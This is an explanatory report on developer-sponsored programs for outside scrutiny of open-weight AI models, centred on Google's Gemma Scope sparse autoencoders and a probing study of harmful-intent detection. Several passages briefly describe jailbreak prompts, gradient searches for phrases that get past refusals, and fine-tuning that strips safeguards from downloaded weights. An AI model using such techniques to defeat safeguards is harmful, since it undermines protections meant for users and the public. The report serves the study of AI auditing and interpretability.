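# Developer-sponsored programs for outside scrutiny of open-weight AI models

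## What are sponsored scrutiny programs, and what would make scrutiny independent?

An open-weight AI model, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one that anyone can download, run and modify using its published weights, the numerical parameters set during training. A company that publishes weights often also offers something to outsiders (people it does not employ) who want to look for flaws in the model: a tool for studying its internal workings, a filter that flags harmful text, a set of security tests, a contest with prize money, or free use of the company's servers. These offers are sponsored scrutiny programs, and the developer is the sponsor.

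In the policy dispute over open weights, supporters argue that publishing a model lets many people examine it, which makes it safer. Whether this happens depends on who examines the model, with what tools and on whose terms. A sponsored program can let the model's developer decide several of these things.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

A chat user can type a prompt and read the reply. A programming interface, or API, lets software send thousands of prompts, and some developers also let API customers train a model further, on the developer's servers and under its rules. In both cases the developer can log the queries, change the model or close the account. Auditors call access "black-box" when the examiner sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

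*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper of MIT and co-authors, describes what an examiner can do with a model's weights beyond querying it. The examiner can search the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, for a pattern that appears when a request is harmful. The examiner can also use gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, to search for a phrase that gets past the model's refusals by calculation rather than guesswork. Finally, the examiner can fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, to learn whether its safeguards survive and whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed.

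A private copy also stays the same from month to month, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment.

Most open releases include the weights but not the training data or the training pipeline. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most such models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. An outsider with the weights therefore lacks much of what Casper and co-authors call outside-the-box access: the data, the development records and the results of the company's own tests.

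People who want to strip out the safeguards can use the same download. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Casper said it was hard to overstate how beneficial the safety research on open models is. He then listed the drawbacks: copies spread permanently, nobody can reliably monitor them, and enough work will undo any built-in protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that regrets a release cannot recall it.

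### The "many eyes" argument, link by link

The idea that openness makes a system safer comes from open-source software, whose human-readable code anyone may inspect and change. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the idea its slogan in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds. In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

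Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, applied the argument to AI in 2026. He wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that widely deployed open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find vulnerabilities, harden the systems and upgrade to the latest version.

For a flaw in an open-weight model, this reasoning needs five things to happen in turn:

1. The weights are available.
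2. Someone qualified looks.
3. That person finds the flaw.
4. The finder reports it to someone who can act on it.
5. The people running copies of the model install a fix.

Each step depends on the one before, so modest weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights have been released and that each of the other four steps succeeds 70% of the time when the previous one has succeeded. Only about one flaw in four would then lead to repaired copies (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

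Publishing the weights lets outsiders test a model, but weights are harder to inspect than source code because nobody can read billions of parameters line by line. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept that open models invite worldwide testing, but they think the analogy to software is weaker here. Outsiders can run any test that does not require knowing how the developer made the model, but they can often only guess why a flaw arose. The essay's example is a model's overuse of "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text. An outsider cannot confirm this without access to that text.

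Security practitioners have long doubted the second link. Theo de Raadt of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit its code for security holes, told eWeek's *Does Openness Help or Hurt?* that he did not accept the many-eyes argument because most of the people looking are not qualified. The same article attributed the problem to the low pay for auditing open-source code. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) broadly favors transparency but repeats security expert Bruce Schneier's condition that openness helps only if people actually study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) records a participant at a government meeting on software supply chains saying that no one is really reviewing open-source code. That is a single remark, but Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) treats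 the failure of Linus's Law as common knowledge. The post instead attributes good open-source code to programmers' worry that someone might look, and suggests that language models may now be changing the situation.

Even a qualified reader can miss a flaw. Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* describes security review as complex and boring, since a weakness may arise only when features in distant parts of a program interact. For example, two errors in Kerberos, a widely used login system, were exploitable only together.

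Outside scrutiny has also succeeded. In the early 1990s the software company Borland put a back door into its InterBase database, where it stayed for at least six years. Borland published the source code in July 2000. Outside developers found the back door that December, and a repair soon followed. But finding it took five months, even though anyone could have spotted its password by dumping the program file as text.

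The fourth link depends on incentives and norms. *Open source software* (1999), an article from IBM's developerWorks site excerpted by the news site Linux Today, warned that people who find a security problem may not report it. Computer security now usually relies on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Hall and colleagues find that AI lags well behind this practice. The terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the necessary testing, and developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. Open weights remove part of the obstacle, because a person running a private copy has no account to lose, but that person still needs somewhere to send the report and a reason to send it.

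The software analogy fits worst at the fifth link. The host of a closed model can change it for every user at once. With open weights, updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, as Tse and colleagues note, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says there is no way to ensure that all existing copies receive safety updates. Zuckerberg's point about easy upgrades holds for a company that wants a safer model, but not for a person who wants the unsafe one. A software patch protects users from attackers, but when the flaw is that a model will help with an attack, the attacker is a user and has good reason to keep the old copy.

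A finding can still be useful when this last step fails. Businesses can use it to decide against a model, developers to improve the next version, and regulators to judge whether a release was wise.

### Four kinds of sponsored program

Sponsors mostly work on the middle of the chain, where openness alone guarantees nothing.

Some programs release research tools built for a particular model. Google's *Gemma Scope* is a collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each item corresponds to a concept a person can name.

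Others publish safety classifiers and benchmarks. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe according to a written list of harms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced a project that began with one of each.

Some sponsored programs award prizes for results. OpenAI put up $500,000 in prizes for people who found new safety flaws in its model gpt-oss-20b, Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported. This kind of testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, is called red teaming.

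Developers use grants and access to support work in advance, in cash or in kind. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. The credits are prepaid use of the company's machines through Tinker, its training service.

| Kind of program | Example | Sponsor | Date | Link it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
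| Released instruments | Gemma Scope | Google | July 2024 | Finding the flaw |
| Safety classifiers and benchmarks | Purple Llama | Meta | December 2023 | Finding the flaw; limiting harm in use |
| Prizes | gpt-oss-20b red-teaming challenge | OpenAI | August 2025 | Getting people to look and report |
| Grants and access | Tinker safety research grants | Thinking Machines | 2026 | Getting qualified people to look |

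No kind of program helps much with the fifth link. A classifier comes closest, since a business can use one to block some of a flawed model's bad replies without waiting for new weights, but anyone running a private copy can leave it out.

### Five tests of independence

Evaluators who accept money and tools from a developer can still be independent, depending on which decisions the developer controls in return. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgment on method and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. In a sponsored program, the developer and the supplier are often the same company.

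Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list what the leading AI companies now largely control in the testing of their products: what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Adapted to open-weight models, these concerns give five tests:

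1. Who picks the question?
2. Who supplies the method?
3. Who controls access to the model and to the machines it runs on?
4. Who pays?
5. Who decides on publication?

The answer to each can be the examiner, the sponsor, or some mixture. An invented case shows how to work them out.

A company releases an open-weight model called Heron and offers researchers $30,000 in credits on its training service. A pharmacist at a Kenyan university wants to know whether Heron gives dangerous advice about medicine doses in Swahili. The call for proposals lists six topics the company finds promising. Neither Swahili nor medicine is among them, but the company also accepts other ideas, and she wins a grant. The result on the first test is mixed but leans toward the examiner, because she chose the question herself, although the company selected her proposal.

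The company suggests its own safety classifier as the method, which would label thousands of replies in an afternoon. The classifier's list of harms covers weapons, hate speech and self-harm but not wrong doses, so it marks a reply that recommends four times the safe amount of a painkiller as safe. If she relies on it, she will report few problems, in good faith, because of the categories the sponsor chose. She would be using her own method if she asked two Swahili-speaking pharmacists to grade a sample of replies by hand.

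The terms let the company end her server credits at any time. She could still complete the first half of her study, because she has downloaded Heron and the company cannot take that copy back. But the second half, fine-tuning Heron on Kenyan prescribing guidelines, would stop because it runs on the company's servers.

Payment is also mixed, since her university pays her salary and the sponsor pays for the computing. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Credits also tie the work to one company's service, whereas cash would let her rent machines elsewhere.

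Under the publication terms, she is asked to send the company a draft thirty days ahead, and the company has no power to block the paper. That resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, so she passes on this question. If the company instead had to approve the text, the public might never learn what she found, even though she chose the question and designed the method. The five answers shouldn't be added into a score, because a veto over publication can undo the benefit of four good answers.

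This last test already causes friction at companies whose strongest models are closed. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to placing outside evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings arose almost at once. Outside examiners of an open-weight model at least don't need an invitation from the developer. *Increased security through open source* (2008) describes the same advantage in open-source software, where users can hire an evaluator of their choice and several teams can check the same system independently.

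It is less certain how independent an examiner can be while someone else owns the machines. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa and found that projects that controlled the design of an evaluation but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. The sample is small and was coded from published documents, but the finding suggests that the third and fourth tests deserve as much attention as the first, which sponsors can satisfy most easily, by inviting open proposals.

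Independence is also different from quality. An independent examiner can do careless work, and the best available tool can come from a sponsor.

### Two ways to read the programs

One reading is that sponsors make possible scrutiny that otherwise wouldn't happen. Careful review is tedious, few people can do it, and those who can have better-paid options. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money for outside assessment as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into. On this view, it would be odd to refuse help from the organizations that have the money, the machines and the closest knowledge of the models. The security company RSA set a precedent by inviting the public to find weaknesses in its systems and offering prizes, which people eventually claimed. A sponsor that publishes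 a tool also gives up much of its say over how people use it. Some sponsors also leave the choice of topic open, as Thinking Machines does by calling its list of research directions deliberately non-exhaustive.

The rival reading is that the programs direct attention to what the sponsor wants examined. Qualified people are scarce, so working on a sponsor's question leaves them less time for others. OpenAI's contest came with a list of topics of interest and a judging panel that included its own staff, and Meta's first tools covered areas that were already priorities in its own products. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarizes a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves." Chowdhury heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, so she has a stake in the matter. Sponsors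 can influence what gets studied without censoring anything. Adan and colleagues draw on the work of Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers dependent on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. Such pressure is hard to detect because there is no record of the studies that nobody proposed.

The two readings differ mainly on what the outsiders would have done without the program. If the pharmacist would have gone back to her ordinary teaching, the grant produced a study that would not otherwise exist. If she would have tested a rival's model, or the same model on a question less comfortable for its maker, the grant diverted her from that work. A single program can do both, drawing in newcomers while diverting people already at work. Evidence for the first reading would include outsiders using a sponsor's tools for purposes the sponsor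 never listed, or publishing results it would not have liked. Evidence for the second would include researchers changing subject when the money arrived, or models without a sponsor going unexamined while equally risky sponsored ones attracted many researchers.

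## What does Google's Gemma Scope let outside researchers see inside a model?

Anyone who has downloaded Gemma can record its activations, but these are unlabeled numbers, thousands for every word of text. Google's sparse autoencoders turn these numbers into something closer to a list of concepts. Google released the first set of autoencoders, Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 in July 2024 and a much larger set for Gemma 3 in December 2025.

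### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it represents the token as a list of numbers. In the smallest version of Gemma 2, the list has 2,304 entries.

It is often hard to tell what a single neuron, a unit that outputs one number, represents by collecting the texts that make the number large, because the same neuron may respond to legal citations, Korean place names and recipes. Researchers call this polysemanticity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives one proposed cause, called superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than a layer has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction (a pattern spread over many numbers), and the directions overlap. More directions fit if they don't have to be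 at right angles, just as a sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular lines but can fit three arrows 120 degrees apart. The overlap causes little confusion as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

If this is right, the readable units are directions, and the hard part is finding them. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can find the direction for one concept if the examiner supplies labeled examples, so it helps only with flaws the examiner already suspects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It learns a large set of directions that together account for the activations, and people then work out what each one means.

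Two papers from 2023, one led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the other by Hoagy Cunningham, found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on small language models produced directions people could interpret. In 2024, teams at OpenAI and Anthropic applied the method to much larger models. Google's 2024 paper on Gemma Scope noted that those models were proprietary, which made it hard for others to build on the results. SAEs can also cost far more to train than probes, which the paper said limited research outside industry. Google intended Gemma Scope to remove both obstacles.

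### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns to copy an activation while using only a few items from its dictionary. Researchers call each item a latent, and each latent has a direction with as many numbers as the activation. Given an activation x, the SAE takes four steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights and adds a learned bias, which gives one score per latent: z = W_enc x + b_enc.
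2. A function called JumpReLU sets a score to zero if it is below that latent's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each latent learns its own threshold.
3. The remaining scores form the sparse code f, in which most entries are zero. A latent with a nonzero entry is active, or "fires".
4. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction d by its score and adds up the results, plus another bias: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

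Training adjusts the weights, biases and thresholds to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. L0 is the number of active latents. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for using one fewer latent.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model's activation has just two numbers, x = (3, 4.5), and the SAE has three latents. The "red" latent has the direction (1, 0), the "triangle" latent (0, 1), and the "red triangle" latent (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same three directions, all biases are zero, and every threshold is 5.

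The red latent scores 3 and the triangle latent 4.5, so JumpReLU sets both to zero. The red-triangle latent scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4, which JumpReLU keeps. The sparse code is (0, 0, 5.4), and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). This is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

With different thresholds, the red and triangle latents could fire instead. The code would then be (3, 4.5, 0), and the copy would be exact but use two latents. If λ is 0.2, the single latent has a loss of 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29 and the pair has a loss of 0.4, so training favors the single latent. If λ is 0.05, the losses are 0.14 and 0.10, so training favors the pair.

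The decoder also lets researchers test what a latent does, using a method called steering. Adding 2 × (1, 0) to the activation (3, 4.5) gives (5, 4.5), which is more "red" but no more "triangle". The model then continues its computation from the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether its reply changes. Without steering, a researcher knows only that a latent fires on certain texts, not whether it influences what the model writes.

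### The 2024 release for Gemma 2

Google's main release held more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of these probably overlap. The total is large mostly because Google trained SAEs on every layer of two models, one with about 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, the other with 9 billion and 42 layers. It covered three sites in each layer: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. With two dictionary sizes at each site, that comes to 408 SAEs (68 layers × 3 sites × 2 sizes). Google also covered three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Counting versions that differ only in how many latents fire, it published more than 2,000 SAEs.

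The smallest dictionaries have about 16,000 latents and the largest about a million. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Google saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

An outsider can train a single SAE with far less computing power than a full suite requires. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes training one with 6,144 latents on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. But the project used Gemma Scope for its main Gemma 2 results and its own SAEs for intermediate experiments. A full suite is most useful to a researcher who doesn't know in advance which layer to examine, or who wants to follow a computation from one layer to the next.

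Google released the SAEs under the CC-BY-4.0 license, which lets anyone use and adapt them if they credit Google. Google also gave some researchers early access and thanked them in its paper as beta testers.

### What Gemma Scope 2 added

Google DeepMind released the second version on December 19, 2025, and said that, as far as it knew, this was the largest release of interpretability tools by any AI lab to that date (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first version, and training SAEs and related networks with over 1 trillion parameters in total, far more than the 27 billion in the largest model under study.

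| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B in full, 27B in part | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B in full |
| Chat versions | 9B only, at three layers | All five sizes |
| Latents per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Networks spanning several layers | None | Crosscoders for every size; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
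| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |

The five sizes make ten models because Google publishes each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as a chat model, which is trained further to answer users. The original SAEs came almost entirely from base models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the chat SAEs by continuing to train the base SAEs on Gemma's own replies to prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The chat SAEs matter for outside scrutiny because chat behavior includes refusals and responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals).

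At every layer, researchers can choose between dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. At four layers, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, more sizes are available, including a million latents for the residual stream. Researchers can also choose how many latents are active at once. In the first release, λ set this number indirectly. For the second, the team chose a target and penalized the squared distance from it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* groups the targets into small (10 to 20 active latents), medium (30 to 60) and large (90 to 150), and recommends medium with 262,000 latents for most people. Having fewer active latents gives a shorter list that is easier to read but leaves out more of the activation.

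An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the next part of the network computes its result. A transcoder captures more of that computation. It is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active latents, so each latent represents a piece of the computation. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, they can calculate the direct influence of one transcoder latent on another with simple multiplications. Some of Google's transcoders also have a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output that handles the linear part of what the MLP does and leaves the latents to represent the rest.

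Some concepts are spread over several layers, so separate SAEs would each find only a fragment. A crosscoder uses one shared dictionary for several layers, here the four listed above. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the computations of all the MLPs in a model. These networks take a lot of compute because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of layers, and Google published them only for the two smallest models. Researchers who want to trace a complete computation in the 27-billion-parameter model must piece it together from single-layer transcoders.

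Google also changed the training to address a known flaw. In the toy example, a high λ led the SAE to use one "red triangle" latent where a person would probably want two. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* calls this composition and describes a related problem called absorption. A latent may fire on every word that starts with E except "Elephant", because a more specialized elephant latent fires on that word instead. An examiner who relied on a latent for harmful requests could miss a whole category of harm for the same reason.

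Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, builds several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest must reconstruct the activation without the larger ones, so it has to keep the general concepts. The larger dictionaries add specific concepts. The paper reports less absorption on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

### Looking up a latent on Neuronpedia

The latents in an SAE file are numbered but not named. Most people find out what a latent responds to on Neuronpedia, a website run separately from Google that hosts pages for tens of millions of latents from many models. Visitors can search the site's labels by meaning, enter a sentence to see which latents fire on it most strongly, or steer a model with a chosen latent. Outside programs can use all of these functions too.

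In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced pages for more than 64 million latents from the ten Gemma 3 models, produced in collaboration with Google DeepMind. They also added circuit tracing for Gemma 3, using software that Anthropic had published. Circuit tracing draws an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents that contributed to a particular output word and how they influenced one another. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might run from a Dallas latent through a Texas latent to "Austin".

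The labels call for some caution. One page on Neuronpedia labels latent 26055, from layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter chat model, "at least 6 months". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote that label, and the page gives no score for its accuracy. Nobody could label all 64 million latents by hand, so one Google model describes much of what outsiders see inside another.

McDougall and colleagues test automatic labels by having a language model write an explanation of a latent from sample texts, then use that explanation to predict which other texts make the latent fire. Latents that fire rarely tend to score better. But the test covers only when a latent fires. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label may describe the texts that make a latent fire without describing what happens when someone turns it up.

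*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) gives an example from the chat version of Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model. Latents labeled "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined" had no effect, although they looked like the natural explanation for the model's decision to ask the user a question. The latents that did change the reply had labels such as "questions and inquiries" and mainly affected its opening words. The paper includes its Neuronpedia labels as illustration, not as evidence.

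### From a made-up basketball player to a causal test

Javier Ferrando, a researcher in Barcelona, and Oscar Obeso of ETH Zürich used the first Gemma Scope to study why chatbots sometimes invent facts about people who don't exist and sometimes say they don't know. For example, a chatbot asked when Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, was born may do either.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used the SAEs available on Neuronpedia, at the site's default level of sparsity. A reader can therefore start retracing the study there by entering the question and listing the latents that fire on "Brown". The researchers needed many more names to find out whether any of these latents tracked something general.

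The researchers took players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how often each latent in every layer fired on the last token of known names and of unknown ones. A latent's score was the difference between the two rates, so one that fired on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known names would score 75 points.

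A latent can score well on basketball players just because it responds to something about basketball, so the researchers ranked each latent by its worst score across the four categories. They also removed any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents came from the middle layers. One fired on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another fired on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

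The researchers then tested whether these directions affect the model's refusals. When they added the "unknown" direction to the 2-billion-parameter chat model's activations on 100 questions about unknown names, the model refused to answer almost every time. Adding the same direction also made it refuse a question about a famous player. The "known" direction had a smaller effect. It lowered the refusal rate slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

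The added direction was about twice as large as the activation, and a push of that size might disrupt a model in any direction, so the team compared the results with those from ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength. They also did the reverse, altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This second experiment is more convincing because it removes something the model normally uses. The team saw similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1, for which they used an SAE suite called LlamaScope.

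They also traced part of the mechanism. When the model answers a factual question, some of its attention components fetch facts from the position of the name. The "unknown" direction reduced these components' attention to the name, so less information reached the position where the model generates its answer.

With Gemma Scope, outside researchers could locate an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and show that removing it changes how often the chatbot makes things up. This was a new kind of evidence for outsiders because questioning the chatbot through an API could have measured how often it makes things up, but could not have revealed the signal or its effect.

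Ferrando and Obeso were not entirely outsiders, however. They were among Gemma Scope's beta testers, and their two co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google and helped build it. Hallucination was also one of the problems Google hoped the tools would help with. So although the study is good evidence that Gemma Scope works, it is weaker evidence that the tools bring scrutiny Google would not have chosen.

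*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a more independent example, with all four authors at the University of Luxembourg. They used Gemma Scope 2 on the 4-billion-parameter chat model to compare its activations when it answers as an ordinary assistant, plays an assigned character or writes a story. From 42,500 samples, they narrowed tens of thousands of active latents to between 108 and 225 per layer, and they steered the model with each one.

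Some of these latents switched the model between detached answers and an immersed, storytelling style. They sometimes became active when a user of the ordinary assistant expressed strong emotion, and the replies turned theatrical and bizarre. This is relevant to any company that plans to offer Gemma to distressed users. The researchers used another AI model to judge the steered replies and checked its judgments by hand. They also confirmed their key findings on Llama.

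### What the release leaves out

Like most developers of open-weight models, Google has not released the text it trained Gemma on. It trained the SAEs on the same kind of text, so outsiders can't inspect most of that either. Even a researcher who found a latent for the overuse of "delve" couldn't trace the habit to particular documents.

The missing text also affects what the dictionaries contain. PAIR, a Google research group, mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope latents and found that many concerned programming, probably because the training text contained a lot of code. In Google's own tests of the first release, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and its researchers suspected this was because the training text was mostly English. Someone who wanted to examine Gemma's medical advice in Swahili would therefore be using SAEs trained mostly on English. McDougall and colleagues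 trained the second version on text as well, although the larger Gemma 3 models also accept images.

An SAE's copy of an activation is never perfect, so part of every activation is also missing. Google's researchers say that SAEs miss some concepts completely, and that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. If no latent for deception turns up, the model may still represent deception in a form the SAE failed to capture. With Gemma Scope, an examiner can show that something is present in a model much more easily than that it is absent.

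The most important omission from Gemma Scope is Gemini, the proprietary family of models behind Google's own products. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) mistakenly said that the tools interpret Gemini 3, but they cover Gemma 3. An SAE fits the activations of one model. It can carry over from a base model to the chat version made from it, as Ferrando's study found, but not to a different model with different internal directions. Outsiders would also need Gemini's activations, which Google doesn't provide, so only Google can look inside Gemini to check whether something found in Gemma also occurs there.

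### No official version for Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 in 2026. According to Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models*, it comes in four versions, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and uses some of the technology behind Gemini 3. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have released a Gemma Scope for Gemma 4. In August, Google's documentation page offered the tools only for Gemma 3 and Gemma 2.

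Other people have trained some of the missing SAEs for Gemma 4. *BioRefusalAudit* trained its own for a small version in the spring because no official one existed. Shaw (2026), in *gemma-loupe*, published SAEs trained on English web pages for all 35 text layers of the same model. *Gemma 4 SAEs*, by David Chanin, who develops SAE software in the organization behind Neuronpedia, also covers the largest version. Each of these covers far less than Google's Gemma 3 release, which has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten models.

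The delay may not mean much, since Gemma Scope 2 appeared about nine months after Gemma 3. But when the team announced Gemma Scope 2, they said they had already lowered the priority of fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

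## Why did Gemma Scope's makers cut back the research behind it?

By the time Gemma Scope 2 appeared, the Google DeepMind team behind it had been moving away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for nine months. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and six Google DeepMind colleagues published an informal report on a practical test of SAEs. Seven of the eight had co-written the original Gemma Scope paper. SAEs performed worse in the test than linear probes, an older method that needs much less compute.

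### Detecting harmful intent

Nobody has a list of the concepts Gemma uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's dictionary is correct. They had mostly judged SAEs by how closely the SAEs reproduced an activation with a given number of latents. The team wanted a test that didn't depend on interpretability, and reasoned that if SAEs were as useful as people hoped, they should already help with some important task.

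The researchers chose to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, a task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A linear probe can put weight on every number in an activation, so it may learn chance patterns in its training data, such as in punctuation. A probe restricted to a few readable SAE latents has fewer such patterns to learn and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

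For training, the team combined harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca, both public collections. It hid some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, including role-play prompts. It also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

A further 3,850 examples came from other collections and used other disguises, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous text in capitals. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution. This set mattered most because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, and a detector has to catch ones it wasn't trained on.

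The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The best single latent could not properly separate the training examples. A probe using about twenty latents fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

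The SAEs' training data was one possible reason they did worse than the linear probe. Gemma Scope's original chat SAEs were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user messages, not on Gemma's own replies. The team trained new SAEs on real chat data from scratch and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

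Some of the loss occurred in the SAE's copy of each activation, which left out information that helps to identify harmful intent. In another check, the researchers trained a linear probe on this copy instead of the activation itself. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when trained on the activations themselves.

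The team could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma has no single concept of it. What counts as "harmful" depends partly on the judgment of whoever labels the data. But the linear probe did very well on new prompts, which would be odd if the concept were hopelessly vague.

Outsiders can copy this design but not repeat the test exactly, because part of the unfamiliar set came from an internal Google chat collection.

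### What the team stopped doing

After this result, the team gave lower priority to fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs. It kept SAEs as one tool among several and planned to spend more time comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that write out their reasoning.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the harmful-intent test alone would not have justified this change. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and other kinds of probing. SAEs had succeeded mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

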